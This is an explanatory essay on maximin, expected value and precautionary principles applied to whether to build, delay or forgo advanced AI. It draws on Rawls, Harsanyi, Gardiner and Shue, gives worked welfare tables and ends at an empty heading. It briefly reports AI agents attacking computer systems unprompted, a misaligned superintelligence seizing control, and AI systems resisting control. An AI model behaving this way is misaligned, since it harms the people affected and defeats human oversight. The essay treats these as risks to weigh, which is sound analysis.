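# Maximin, the Worst-Off Generation and Precaution in Decisions about Advanced AI

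## The choice between building, delaying and forgoing advanced AI

Maximin is a rule for making decisions when the outcomes are uncertain. Anyone who follows it picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The American philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he argued that people choosing the basic principles of their society should follow it. Other philosophers have since applied it to threats such as climate change, where one generation's decisions affect how well later generations live.

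Advanced AI poses a similar problem with higher stakes. The term covers systems that would match or outdo people at most intellectual work, up to superintelligence, which would far exceed any human mind. Such systems might cure diseases that now kill millions of people every year, but they might also kill everyone. If maximin or one of the looser rules known as precautionary principles is the right rule for this choice, there may be a strong case for restraint, meaning a deliberate slowing, a pause, or a conditional or permanent ban. The strength of that case depends a good deal on whose worst outcome one compares and on what happens to people while they wait.

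### Three options

A society able to build advanced AI can build it now, delay it while researchers work on making it safe, or never build it.

The hoped-for benefits of building advanced AI successfully are very large. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) suggests that it could also provide therapies that restore old people to youthful health, and help avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

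Failure could mean an AI catastrophe, an outcome that kills most or all people or permanently ruins their prospects. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) argues that a machine could in principle far surpass humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Such a machine may arrive soon, though Häggström considers the timing much more debatable than the possibility. Unless its makers manage to give it goals that fit human values, it may pursue quite different goals at human expense.

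Häggström compares the decision to a taxi ride in which the driver reaches a canal bridge that has just begun to lift and asks the family in the back whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström then lists how AI differs: nobody has reliable probabilities for it, the stakes are vastly greater, and AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the people whose lives they put at risk. He thinks all of these differences call for even more restraint. The point about stakes is less clear-cut than the others, because the possible benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer, are also far greater than saving five minutes.

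Bostrom prefers a medical comparison. A patient with severe heart disease can have a dangerous operation now, wait in case a better surgeon turns up, or refuse surgery and live with a rising daily risk of death. Unlike the passenger, who gets home five minutes late by declining the jump, the patient who declines the operation soon dies anyway. Bostrom therefore describes the choice about AI as one between different risky trajectories, with no safe baseline. Neither comparison covers later generations, though. An operation decides one patient's future, whereas an AI catastrophe could also determine whether anyone comes afterwards.

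All of these options had political backers in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House reached an accord with AI companies, whose terms *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same month, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that US lawmakers had presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) took a position between these two, calling a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" while asking the industry to slow down. Amodei had changed his mind about the pace because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

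### Ways of choosing

Suppose a commuter can get to a job interview by train, which always takes 50 minutes, or by car, which takes 30 minutes on a clear road and 90 if an accident blocks the motorway. Under maximin, the commuter should take the train, because its worst case is 50 minutes and the car's is 90.

Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If the worst outcomes are equal, it compares the second-worst outcomes, and so on. Suppose there are two roads to the same place. Both take 90 minutes after an accident and 30 on a clear day, but in heavy rain one takes 60 minutes and the other 45. Maximin ranks the roads equally because their worst times are the same, while leximin ranks the road that takes 45 minutes in the rain higher.

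Expected value is the average of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If accidents block the motorway on one morning in ten, the average drive takes 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 90 = 36 minutes, so expected value favours the car over the train. That may still be bad advice for someone whose interview starts in an hour. A defender of expected value would reply that the commuter should average how much each outcome matters rather than how many minutes it takes, and so count missing the interview as a heavy loss. Much of the disagreement between the two rules takes this form, in which an apparent problem with averaging may come from the values assigned to the outcomes.

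Maximin looks sensible when people buy home insurance, since the premium makes an ordinary year slightly worse but rules out a ruinous one. It looks much less sensible in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. One option yields 7 in favourable circumstances and 6 in unfavourable ones, while the other yields 15 or 5. Following maximin means choosing the first option, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the favourable circumstances had a probability of 99%, hardly anyone would choose the first option unless some important threshold lay between 5 and 6. Rawls did not think maximin was suitable as a general guide, and he set out conditions that a decision must meet before the rule makes sense.

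A lot depends, then, on whether anyone knows the probabilities. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel, and of "uncertainty" when the possible outcomes are known but nobody can give reliable probabilities for them. Someone going into business with a near stranger faces uncertainty, because no table of frequencies will help them estimate how likely the partner is to be honest. The decision about AI looks much more like a decision under uncertainty than one under risk.

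Expected value can still be used under uncertainty. As Stefansson explains in a review of the theory, a decision-maker without objective probabilities can use subjective ones, which express how confident that person is. Someone with no view about which outcomes are more likely can apply the principle of insufficient reason and treat them all as equally likely. Maximin doesn't require probabilities, which is a large part of its appeal when the evidence is poor.

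Expected value calculations can also give results that are hard to accept when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Häggström considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected death toll is 8,000, which seems like ample reason not to release the model. He gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists have never agreed on whether such multiplications are sound.

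### Fairness and precaution

Rawls came to maximin through a thought experiment about fairness, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing who they will be in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, this "veil of ignorance" hides their class, race, sex, talents, religion and values, as well as the history and wealth of their society. They also do not know which generation they belong to. Similarly, a child who cuts a cake without knowing which slice will be theirs has a strong reason to make the smallest slice as large as possible.

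The veil of ignorance is a weaker reason for maximin than it first seems, because it only makes the choice impartial. The economist John Harsanyi considered the same problem and argued that someone who might turn out to be anyone should assume an equal chance of being each person and choose whatever gives the best average. Maximin needs a further argument that an impartial chooser should give priority to the worst position, and that argument must also apply when the positions are whole generations.

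A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. A parent follows one by throwing out leftovers that smell slightly off without waiting to see whether somebody falls ill. Much of the motive for precaution in public policy comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage.

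Versions of the precautionary principle vary in how much they require. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't specify what to do. The Wingspread statement, written in 1998 by a conference of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further. It says that people should take precautionary measures, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. A government could accept the Rio wording and still let AI companies proceed while it funded safety research. Under the Wingspread wording, the companies would first have to make a case that their systems were safe. Maximin is one way to turn the precautionary principle into an exact rule, and some philosophers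 have defended it as such.

### A worked example

The table below applies these rules to AI. It gives lifetime welfare, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the current generation and the next. The figures are hypothetical and only illustrate how the rules work.

| Option | Present generation if AI is safe | Next generation if AI is safe | Present generation if AI fails | Next generation if AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
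| Build now | 90 | 100 | 10 | no next generation |
| Delay | 65 | 100 | 30 | no next generation |
| Never build | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

If nobody builds advanced AI, it makes no difference whether it would have been safe, so the last row stays at 60 throughout. Delay gives the present generation only 65 even when it goes well, because many of its members grow old or die before the benefits arrive. If delay ends in catastrophe, the present generation gets 30 instead of 10, because its members have lived more of their lives by then.

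Maximin selects "never build" because its lowest figure is 60, against 30 for delay and 10 for building now. Leximin gives the same result, as there is no tie to break. The table gives no figure for a generation that never exists, because philosophers disagree about whether never existing is a level of welfare. Entering a zero would still leave "never build" first. Building now and delay would tie at 0, and leximin would rank delay second because its next-lowest figure is 30, against 10 for building now.

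Expected value can give the opposite answer. Take only the present generation, and let *p* be the probability that AI fails if people build it now:

- Build now: 90 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 90 − 80*p*
- Never build: 60

Building now is worth more when 90 − 80*p* is greater than 60, that is, when *p* is below 37.5%. At a 20% chance of failure, for instance, building now is worth 74. On these figures, someone following this rule could think a catastrophe quite likely and still favour building now.

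Delay needs its own probability of failure, because waiting is meant to make failure less likely. If *q* is the chance of failure after a delay, delay is worth 65 − 35*q* to the present generation, and it beats "never build" only when *q* is below about 14%. Suppose that building now would fail 35% of the time and that waiting would cut this to 5%. Delay then scores 63.25, building now 62 and never building 60. If waiting did not reduce the danger, delay would not be the best option for the present generation at any probability of failure.

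Maximin's verdict is less sensitive to the exact figures than the 37.5% threshold is. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, so its verdict stays the same if the figures change but their order doesn't. The threshold depends on the distances between the figures, so raising the value of life without advanced AI from 60 to 70 lowers the threshold to 25%.

The principle of insufficient reason, which gives every outcome equal probability, does not solve the problem of missing probabilities either, because its result depends on how the outcomes are listed. With two outcomes, safe and failed, *p* is one half, building now is worth 50, and expected value gives the same answer as maximin. But one could as easily count three outcomes by splitting success into a world that cures most diseases and a world that also slows ageing. If both are worth 90, *p* falls to one third, building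 now is worth about 63, and expected value no longer agrees with maximin.

### Two objections

Anyone who takes the maximin verdict as advice about AI has to answer the objection that maximin would forbid all risky progress, since almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has a non-zero chance of setting off a global catastrophe, and he recalls the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. A rule that considers the worst case and ignores its probability seems to forbid crossing the street. Maximin may not even favour "never build". The table assumes a steady 60 without advanced AI, but Bostrom expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow. If a world without AI could also end in extinction, comparing worst cases may no longer identify a best option.

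The other objection is that such rules don't account for the deaths, illness and lost benefits caused by delaying a useful technology. If AI would have been safe, choosing "never build" leaves the present generation at 60 instead of 90. Some of the people who lose out are already old or ill, and by Bostrom's count 170,000 people die every day. Maximin recommends the same choice however many of them a safe AI would have saved, as long as the worst case is unchanged.

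## When maximin is a reasonable rule

Both objections count against using maximin for every decision, but Rawls reserved it for unusual circumstances. These are easiest to see when one person is choosing, does not know how things will turn out, and has only their own prospects to consider.

### Wald's rule

The rule comes from statistics. In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a statistical test without knowing the facts that would show which test was best. Suppose a factory inspector tries out a few light bulbs from each batch to decide whether to accept or scrap it. Accepting a bad batch costs $100 and scrapping a good one costs $40. A strict test scraps 20% of good batches and lets through 10% of bad ones, so its average cost is $8 when the batch is good and $10 when it is bad. A lenient test scraps 5% of good batches and lets through 30% of bad ones, so its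 average costs are $2 and $30. Wald's rule is to compare the higher average cost of each test, $10 against $30, and choose the strict test because its figure is lower. Statisticians call this rule minimax because it minimises the maximum loss, and maximin is the same rule applied to gains.

Wald still used probabilities where he had them. The inspector knows how often each test goes wrong and averages over those errors. But the inspector doesn't know how often the factory produces a bad batch, and the worst case matters only because that rate is unknown. If the inspector learned that one batch in a hundred was bad, the lenient test would cost $2.28 on average and the strict test $8.02, and there would be little reason to stay with the strict one.

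According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s was that a rational person facing uncertainty should use maximin or something close to it. Theorists then noticed that such rules often led to unacceptable choices, and most had given up on maximin by the time Rawls took it up. Expected value became the dominant approach. Defenders of expected value usually average utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the chooser, instead of money.

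### What the rule leaves out

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) illustrates maximin with a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The chooser picks a row without knowing which column will apply.

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| B | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects C, whose worst result is a gain of $500, while A and B could lose $700 and $800. C is also the best choice for someone who treats the three circumstances as equally likely, since it averages $633 while A and B average $433 each. Maximin and expected value disagree only if circumstance 1 is fairly unlikely. If the other two are equally likely, B has a higher average than C once the probability of circumstance 1 falls below about 21%. So maximin looks sensible in this example partly because it selects the same option as expected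 value.

Rawls also gives an example in which the rule looks much worse. Let *n* be any positive whole number. One option pays nothing in bad circumstances and *n* dollars in good ones. The other pays 1/*n* dollars in bad circumstances and 1 dollar in good ones. Maximin always selects the second, because 1/*n* is more than nothing. When *n* is 2, that means giving up a possible extra dollar to guarantee 50 cents, which a cautious person might well do. When *n* is 1,000, it means giving up a possible extra $999 to guarantee a tenth of a cent.

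Probabilities don't change this verdict either. If *p* is the probability of good circumstances, the first option has an expected value of *pn* and the second *p* + (1 − *p*)/*n*. The first is higher whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*n*² − *n* + 1), which is one third when *n* is 2 and about one in a million when *n* is 1,000. Someone following maximin would choose the second option even if good circumstances were almost certain. Rawls accepts that following the rule becomes irrational at some point in this sequence, and he says that maximin is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty".

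### Rawls's three conditions

Any reason to use maximin therefore has to come from the situation. Rawls, borrowing from the economist William Fellner, describes three features of a situation that make the rule plausible. For example, a retired teacher can put her savings into an annuity, which would pay her a comfortable income for life, or into her cousin's new company, which might make her rich or leave her with nothing. Under maximin, she would choose the annuity.

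One condition is that nobody can say confidently how likely the outcomes are. Maximin ignores probabilities, so following it wastes information whenever good probabilities are available. The teacher has none, because the company is new, nobody has sold its product before, and her cousin has never run a business. If she were comparing the annuity with bonds that had failed once in 10,000 cases, the worst case would deserve much less attention. Rawls adds that people have more reason to distrust shaky estimates when they will have to justify an important decision to others.

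The chooser must also care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The annuity already pays for everything the teacher wants to do, so great wealth would add little to her life. If the annuity barely covered her food, and the company were her only chance of ever heating her house, she might reasonably take the gamble. Whether maximin is reasonable therefore depends largely on how good the guaranteed minimum is, and Rawls later said explicitly that it should be quite satisfactory in itself.

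Finally, the rejected options must have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept. If the teacher lost her savings, she would lose her home. If the worst outcome were only a summer without a holiday, maximin would still select the annuity, but the annuity would protect her only from a minor disappointment.

Some arithmetic shows how the conditions work together. Suppose that, compared with taking the annuity, becoming rich would be a gain of 1 for the teacher and losing everything would be a loss of 99. If *p* is the probability that the company fails, the expected gain from investing is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 99, or 1 − 100*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 1%. The threshold is low because she has little to gain and a great deal to lose. She can't be confident that *p* is below it, because the probabilities are unreliable. She would therefore also choose the annuity if she were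 maximizing expected value, unless she had good evidence that the company was extremely safe.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. In a 2001 restatement of his theory, he relaxed this standard, writing that the probabilities need only be partly unreliable if the alternatives could turn out to be intolerable and the guaranteed minimum is reasonably satisfactory. He also described maximin as a rule of thumb that is compatible with maximising expected utility, provided that "utility" records how well each option serves the chooser's fundamental interests. This makes the rule easier to defend, but it also means giving up the idea that maximin is a rival account of rational choice.

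### From one chooser to principles of justice

Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance are in much the same position as the teacher. They can choose the two principles of justice he favoured. The first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, guarantees everyone the same basic rights and liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they improve the position of the worst off. The main alternative is the principle of average utility, under which a society arranges its institutions to maximise average well-being.

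The veil hides everything the parties would need to estimate their chances. They cannot even list the possible societies, which is why Rawls claims only "a relation" between his argument and maximin. His two principles guarantee equal liberty and a decent standard of living, so the parties have little reason to gamble for more, but average utility might permit outcomes that some could not accept. Slavery is the extreme example, though utilitarians may doubt that average utility would ever justify it. In 2001 Rawls gave a less extreme example, in which a large majority benefits from restricting a small minority's religious freedom.

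This argument doesn't depend on the parties being unusually timid. Rawls treats them as trustees for the people they represent, and a trustee should be more careful with someone else's religious freedom than a gambler is with their own money. The parties also agree to live under their principles permanently. Unlike an ordinary chooser, they can't take a risk and try to recover if it goes badly, so they have to be able to accept the worst result.

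This argument is easy to confuse with the difference principle because both give priority to something that is worst. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the two "very different things". The decision rule compares possible outcomes for one chooser, whereas the difference principle compares the positions of different people and may apply even when nothing is uncertain. A society might know exactly how a tax reform would affect everyone and still judge it by its effect on the poorest. By 2001 Rawls thought that the maximin argument strongly supported equal liberties but gave little support to the difference principle, which he defended mainly by appealing to reciprocity between citizens. So a good argument for caution under uncertainty does not establish that the worst-off person or generation always comes first.

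### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome of choosing New York is a bad job and the worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, so maximin selects New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is.

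Suppose the New York job is worth 40, the Chicago job 90, and dying in a crash −100,000. Chicago has the higher expected value if the probability of a crash is below about one in 2,000, and airline flights are far safer than that. Harsanyi thinks maximin's basic fault is its lack of continuity. As the probability of a crash shrinks towards zero, the reason to avoid the flight should shrink with it, but under maximin the reason stays just as strong until the probability reaches zero.

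This is a decisive objection to using maximin for everything, but it doesn't refute Rawls's restricted version, because the flight meets only one of his conditions. A crash is an outcome one could hardly accept, but its probability is well known, and anyone stuck with the New York job would care a good deal about the better one. In 2001 Rawls wrote that maximin would be irrational as a general principle, and that he and Harsanyi had never disagreed about this.

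Harsanyi also argues, more strongly, that maximin is reasonable only when it leads to almost the same choices as expected utility, and that expected utility is always right when the two differ. The teacher's case fits the first part of this claim, since she would choose the annuity by either method at any probability of failure above 1%. The second part is harder to establish with examples like the flight. To show that maximin goes wrong even where Rawls recommends it, Harsanyi would need a case that meets all three conditions and in which maximin still leads to a bad choice.

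### Equal chances behind the veil

Harsanyi used a version of the original position in the 1950s, before Rawls published his own. If a society has *n* people with utilities *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on up to *u*ₙ, and the chooser has a 1/*n* chance of being each of them, the chooser's expected utility is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the society's average utility. A chooser who maximizes expected utility therefore picks the society with the highest average.

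Consider two societies of three people each, with these annual incomes:

| Society | Worst off | Middle | Best off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | $10,000 | $60,000 | $110,000 | $60,000 |
| South | $40,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 | $45,000 |

Maximin selects South. Someone who averaged incomes would select North, but Harsanyi averages utilities, and an extra $1,000 usually matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of utility, Harsanyi's chooser would also select South, because moving from North to South doubles the worst-off person's income twice, while the other two people together lose about one and a half doublings.

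Rawls recognised that if the parties were sufficiently averse to risk, the average principle might in practice come very close to the difference principle. But if the best-off person in North earned more than $150,000, Harsanyi's chooser would switch back to North, while maximin would still select South even if that person earned $1 billion.

### What remains in dispute

Rawls objects that nothing the parties know about their society shows that they are as likely to be one person as another. He adds that they would not want to defend such an important decision to their descendants with probabilities derived from ignorance. Harsanyi replies that the descendants could just as well complain about maximin. Anyone who was not the worst off but had missed out on a life-saving drug or a university education could object that their ancestors had given the worst off too much priority.

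Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone is offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first bet implies that they give the candidate at least a one-half probability of winning, even if they haven't thought about it that way. By the same reasoning, he claims, anyone who follows maximin behaves as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so.

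Following maximin is not quite the same as being pessimistic about probabilities. Suppose a farmer can plant a crop that yields 10 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, a crop that yields nothing in a wet year and 10 in a dry one, or a hardy crop that yields 4 in any weather. Maximin selects the hardy crop, but no probability of rain would make it the best choice on average, because one of the other two must average at least 5. Harsanyi would probably call this a further sign that the rule is irrational. But if a yield of nothing meant starvation, most people would still plant the hardy crop, and Harsanyi could agree with them by arguing that zero understates how bad starvation is.

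The equal chances can also be justified on purely moral grounds, without evidence. Harsanyi notes that they may express the principle that everyone's interests deserve equal weight. In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that the real disagreement is moral. On this reading, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality between persons, while Harsanyi includes them to model an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. If that is right, decision theory alone can't settle which version of the veil is better.

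Harsanyi also disputes the difference principle. He imagines two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic for one. The drug would restore one to full health but give the other, who has terminal cancer, only a few more months. He argues that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient. Rawls replied that his criterion was meant for the large institutions of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. In a postscript, Harsanyi scaled up the example to a health service dividing its staff and money between hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people a decision must affect before different moral principles apply. Rawls could say that a whole society offers better options than a doctor with one dose, but that factual claim would not answer Harsanyi's question about the principle.

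Rawls's argument also has a gap. The parties in the original position don't know the probabilities because he designed the veil to hide them. With a different veil, they could know how many people were in each social position but not which person they would be. They would be just as unable to favour themselves, and would have a much better reason to assume equal chances. Rawls acknowledged in 2001 that he would eventually have to say more to justify hiding this information. Harsanyi never really explains why a minority should accept a serious loss of liberty because others gain more. He thinks the answer depends on the balance of advantages, and gives the example of a poor country that curtails some civil liberties for economic growth. Rawls regarded certain liberties as non-negotiable, so he would see this as a reason to reject the average principle.

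Nobody can simply stipulate that a real decision meets the three conditions. Stephen Gardiner has proposed using maximin for real threats that meet them, but *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) questions whether the reasoning carries over to climate policy. Rawls's thought experiment has a definite chooser and well-defined options, whereas climate policy involves many governments with different problems, and nobody knows in detail how to build a working energy system without carbon emissions in time. An ambitious policy might even provoke voters into electing a government that does nothing. These are good reasons to check each condition against the facts, but they don't rule out a real decision coming close enough to meeting all three.

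### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls's argument is about what people should choose, but he and Harsanyi also disagree about what reasonable people would choose. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) tested whether groups would agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income, and whether they would choose the difference principle. The groups discussed the options and had to decide before anyone knew their own position. Most groups chose to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income.

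The floor gives a different result from both maximin and a simple average. If we add a third society to the example above, with incomes of $25,000, $60,000 and $90,000, the groups' principle with a floor of $20,000 would exclude North and select the new society, whose average is about $58,000. Maximin would still select South. People who choose a floor seem to agree with Rawls that some outcomes are unacceptable, but they still care about gains above the minimum, so his second condition fails. Rawls considered an average with a guaranteed minimum as a rival to the difference principle, and admitted that his case against it was less conclusive than his case against average utility alone.

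Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at Google DeepMind later applied the veil to a question about AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although most participants believed they were human. Some fields had many more trees than others, and a larger harvest earned a larger bonus.

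Participants chose a principle for the assistant, either to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players in the richer fields, or to help the players who started with the greatest disadvantage. People in the control condition knew their own field before choosing, while those behind the veil of ignorance learned theirs only afterwards.

| Study | People recruited | What changed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
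|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game in a virtual field | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged in the two conditions. A ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the people who knew their field chose to help the disadvantaged, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The effect is consistent across the first four studies, but its size is quite uncertain because the two small ones have wide intervals. The fifth study suggests that people need to see a principle described in words before the veil changes their choice.

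Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% in the control condition. Most people who had chosen the largest total harvest and now stood to gain by switching abandoned it in both conditions.

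Fairness seems to have influenced these choices more than caution did. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. Participants gave their explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices made for other reasons. Still, the pattern supports the difference principle more than maximin as a rule for one uncertain chooser. The studies also can't show that people wanted to give the worst off absolute priority, because they didn't offer a floor or any other compromise. Two of the researchers, interviewed in Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), called the work a proof of concept and said that society would need democratic procedures to decide on principles for AI.

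None of these experiments resembles a choice about catastrophe. The largest harvest bonus in the DeepMind studies was £1.50, so the worst outcome was a slightly smaller payment. Participants were randomly assigned to one of four fields, so each had a one-in-four chance of getting any given field. Rawls's conditions require unreliable probabilities and an outcome one could hardly accept, and the tree game had neither. In the earlier experiments, the groups were dividing income, and nobody's life depended on the result. People who want a fair share of trees or money might become much more cautious if a bad outcome could kill everyone, or they might accept a small chance of that outcome to escape a disease that was already killing them.

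## Rawls's conditions tested on advanced AI

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions outside the original position, using them to decide which real threats call for maximin. He called the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. If the choice about AI meets its conditions, maximin is a reasonable rule to use, and there is a strong case for "never build". Otherwise, restraint needs a different justification.

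### Gardiner's principle

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner keeps Rawls's three conditions: probabilities are unreliable, decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes. He adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

Without this addition, an imagined catastrophe would be enough to trigger the rule. A town considering a new phone mast might imagine that the signal will one day drive everyone mad. Nobody has data on how likely that is, the old mast works well enough, and mass madness would be unacceptable. The town would still be foolish to refuse the mast for this reason.

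Gardiner supports the principle with cases in which precaution already seems right, such as buying insurance. He also applies it to climate change, where he thinks people disagree mainly about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this approach and argues that a handful of practices from navigation fit our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule. That view is appealing because a captain in fog, for example, slows down and posts a lookout without working out which course has the best worst case.

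Greg Bognar objects that the principle is redundant because, wherever it applies, treating all outcomes as equally likely and maximising expected utility leads to the same choice. He argues that this method also works where the principle doesn't apply. The usual reply is that equal probabilities only give an illusion of control. Sven Ove Hansson calls this kind of mistake, treating real life like a casino with known odds, the "tuxedo fallacy". The earlier worked example about AI supports the reply, since whether Bognar's method gives the same choice as maximin there depends on how someone lists the outcomes.

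### When one group pays to protect another

Rawls's chooser lives with the result of the choice. In climate policy, by contrast, people now alive pay for cleaner energy, and most of the people they protect are not yet born. Henry Shue and Catriona McKinnon both adapted Rawls-style arguments to this situation, which changes the question from what is prudent to what people owe to others.

Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, gives three conditions that together require prompt action. The possible loss must be massive, the costs of preventing it must not be excessive, and the likelihood of the loss must pass a threshold. A threat passes the threshold if scientists understand how the harm would come about and can see that the conditions for it are building up, even if nobody can put a number on its probability. Shue stresses that an unknown probability is not the same as a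 small one.

He also argues that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster. In such cases, anyone who waits for proof will get it too late to act. In 1978 the glaciologist J. H. Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could melt the West Antarctic ice sheet. By 2014 researchers had found that its collapse was irreversibly under way, although most of the collapse would probably take two or three centuries.

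In *Mitigation gambles* (2018), Shue adds that if people alive today do too little about emissions, they save relatively little, while future people who had no say bear the major losses.

McKinnon compares two bad outcomes. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", people pay for precautions that turn out to be pointless. In "Methane Nightmare", they take no precautions and the climate becomes barely survivable. Her "playing safe" argument starts from the Rawlsian idea that justice requires making the worst-off group as well off as possible, across generations as well as within them. She argues that the nightmare would be a far greater injustice than wasted money, so people should take precautions even though they can't say how probable the nightmare is.

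This argument moves rather quickly from a rule for comparing people to a rule for comparing possible outcomes, and Rawls kept the two separate. Someone could give the worst-off generation absolute priority when the results are certain and still accept a one-in-a-billion chance of harming it. McKinnon avoids this problem in another argument, which says that people should not impose conditions on later generations that they could not accept themselves and that would make justice impossible. A collapsed climate might impose such conditions, while wasted money does not.

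Gains and losses fall differently with AI. A catastrophe would kill people now alive, including those who decided to build the AI, so the choice is closer to the one Rawls's single chooser faces. But safe AI could also give many extra years of life to people who are now ill, which is not a minor gain. The complaint in Shue's *Mitigation gambles* therefore has less force here, though it still applies to AI companies that gamble with other people's lives.

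### Whether the threat is realistic

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the threat to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban AI research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals might make them harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

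Each of these hopes faces a difficulty. AI systems can help improve AI, which makes a lasting technical barrier less likely. A ban has to hold everywhere. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources or resist control. Oversight has to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

Any one of the four would be enough, but if each independently has a 50% chance of working, there is a 6.25% chance that all four fail. To bring the danger below 1%, each would need more than a 68% chance of working, and higher still if they share a weakness. One can reject these numbers, but only quite optimistic estimates make the threat negligible.

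Climate change still meets Shue's threshold more clearly than advanced AI does. Ice sheets have collapsed before, and observation, theory, modelling and the geological record all support the same conclusion. No machine has ever taken over a civilisation, so nobody understands that mechanism nearly as well. AI meets the other half of the threshold more easily, given the self-improvement and unprompted attacks that worried Amodei.

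Shue also describes how to prevent a disaster without fully understanding it, by removing one of its necessary conditions. If a man only punches people who imply that he is getting fat, one can avoid a punch by keeping quiet about his weight, without learning anything about his moods. Rising carbon dioxide seems to be a necessary condition of several climate disasters, and extremely powerful AI is a necessary condition of an AI takeover. Not building such AI would therefore prevent a takeover, and we can know this without knowing whether the machines would use a virus or a financial crash. This shows that restraint could be effective, but not that the threat is credible.

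One alarming model isn't enough to make a threat credible. Steigleder and colleagues criticise the philosopher Eugen Pissarskoi for treating 11°C of warming as a verified possibility because one unusually sensitive climate model produced it. Fear of an AI catastrophe doesn't depend on one such outlier, because many AI researchers take the possibility seriously when asked. The threat therefore meets Gardiner's condition, though on weaker evidence than climate change does.

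### Whether the probabilities are unreliable

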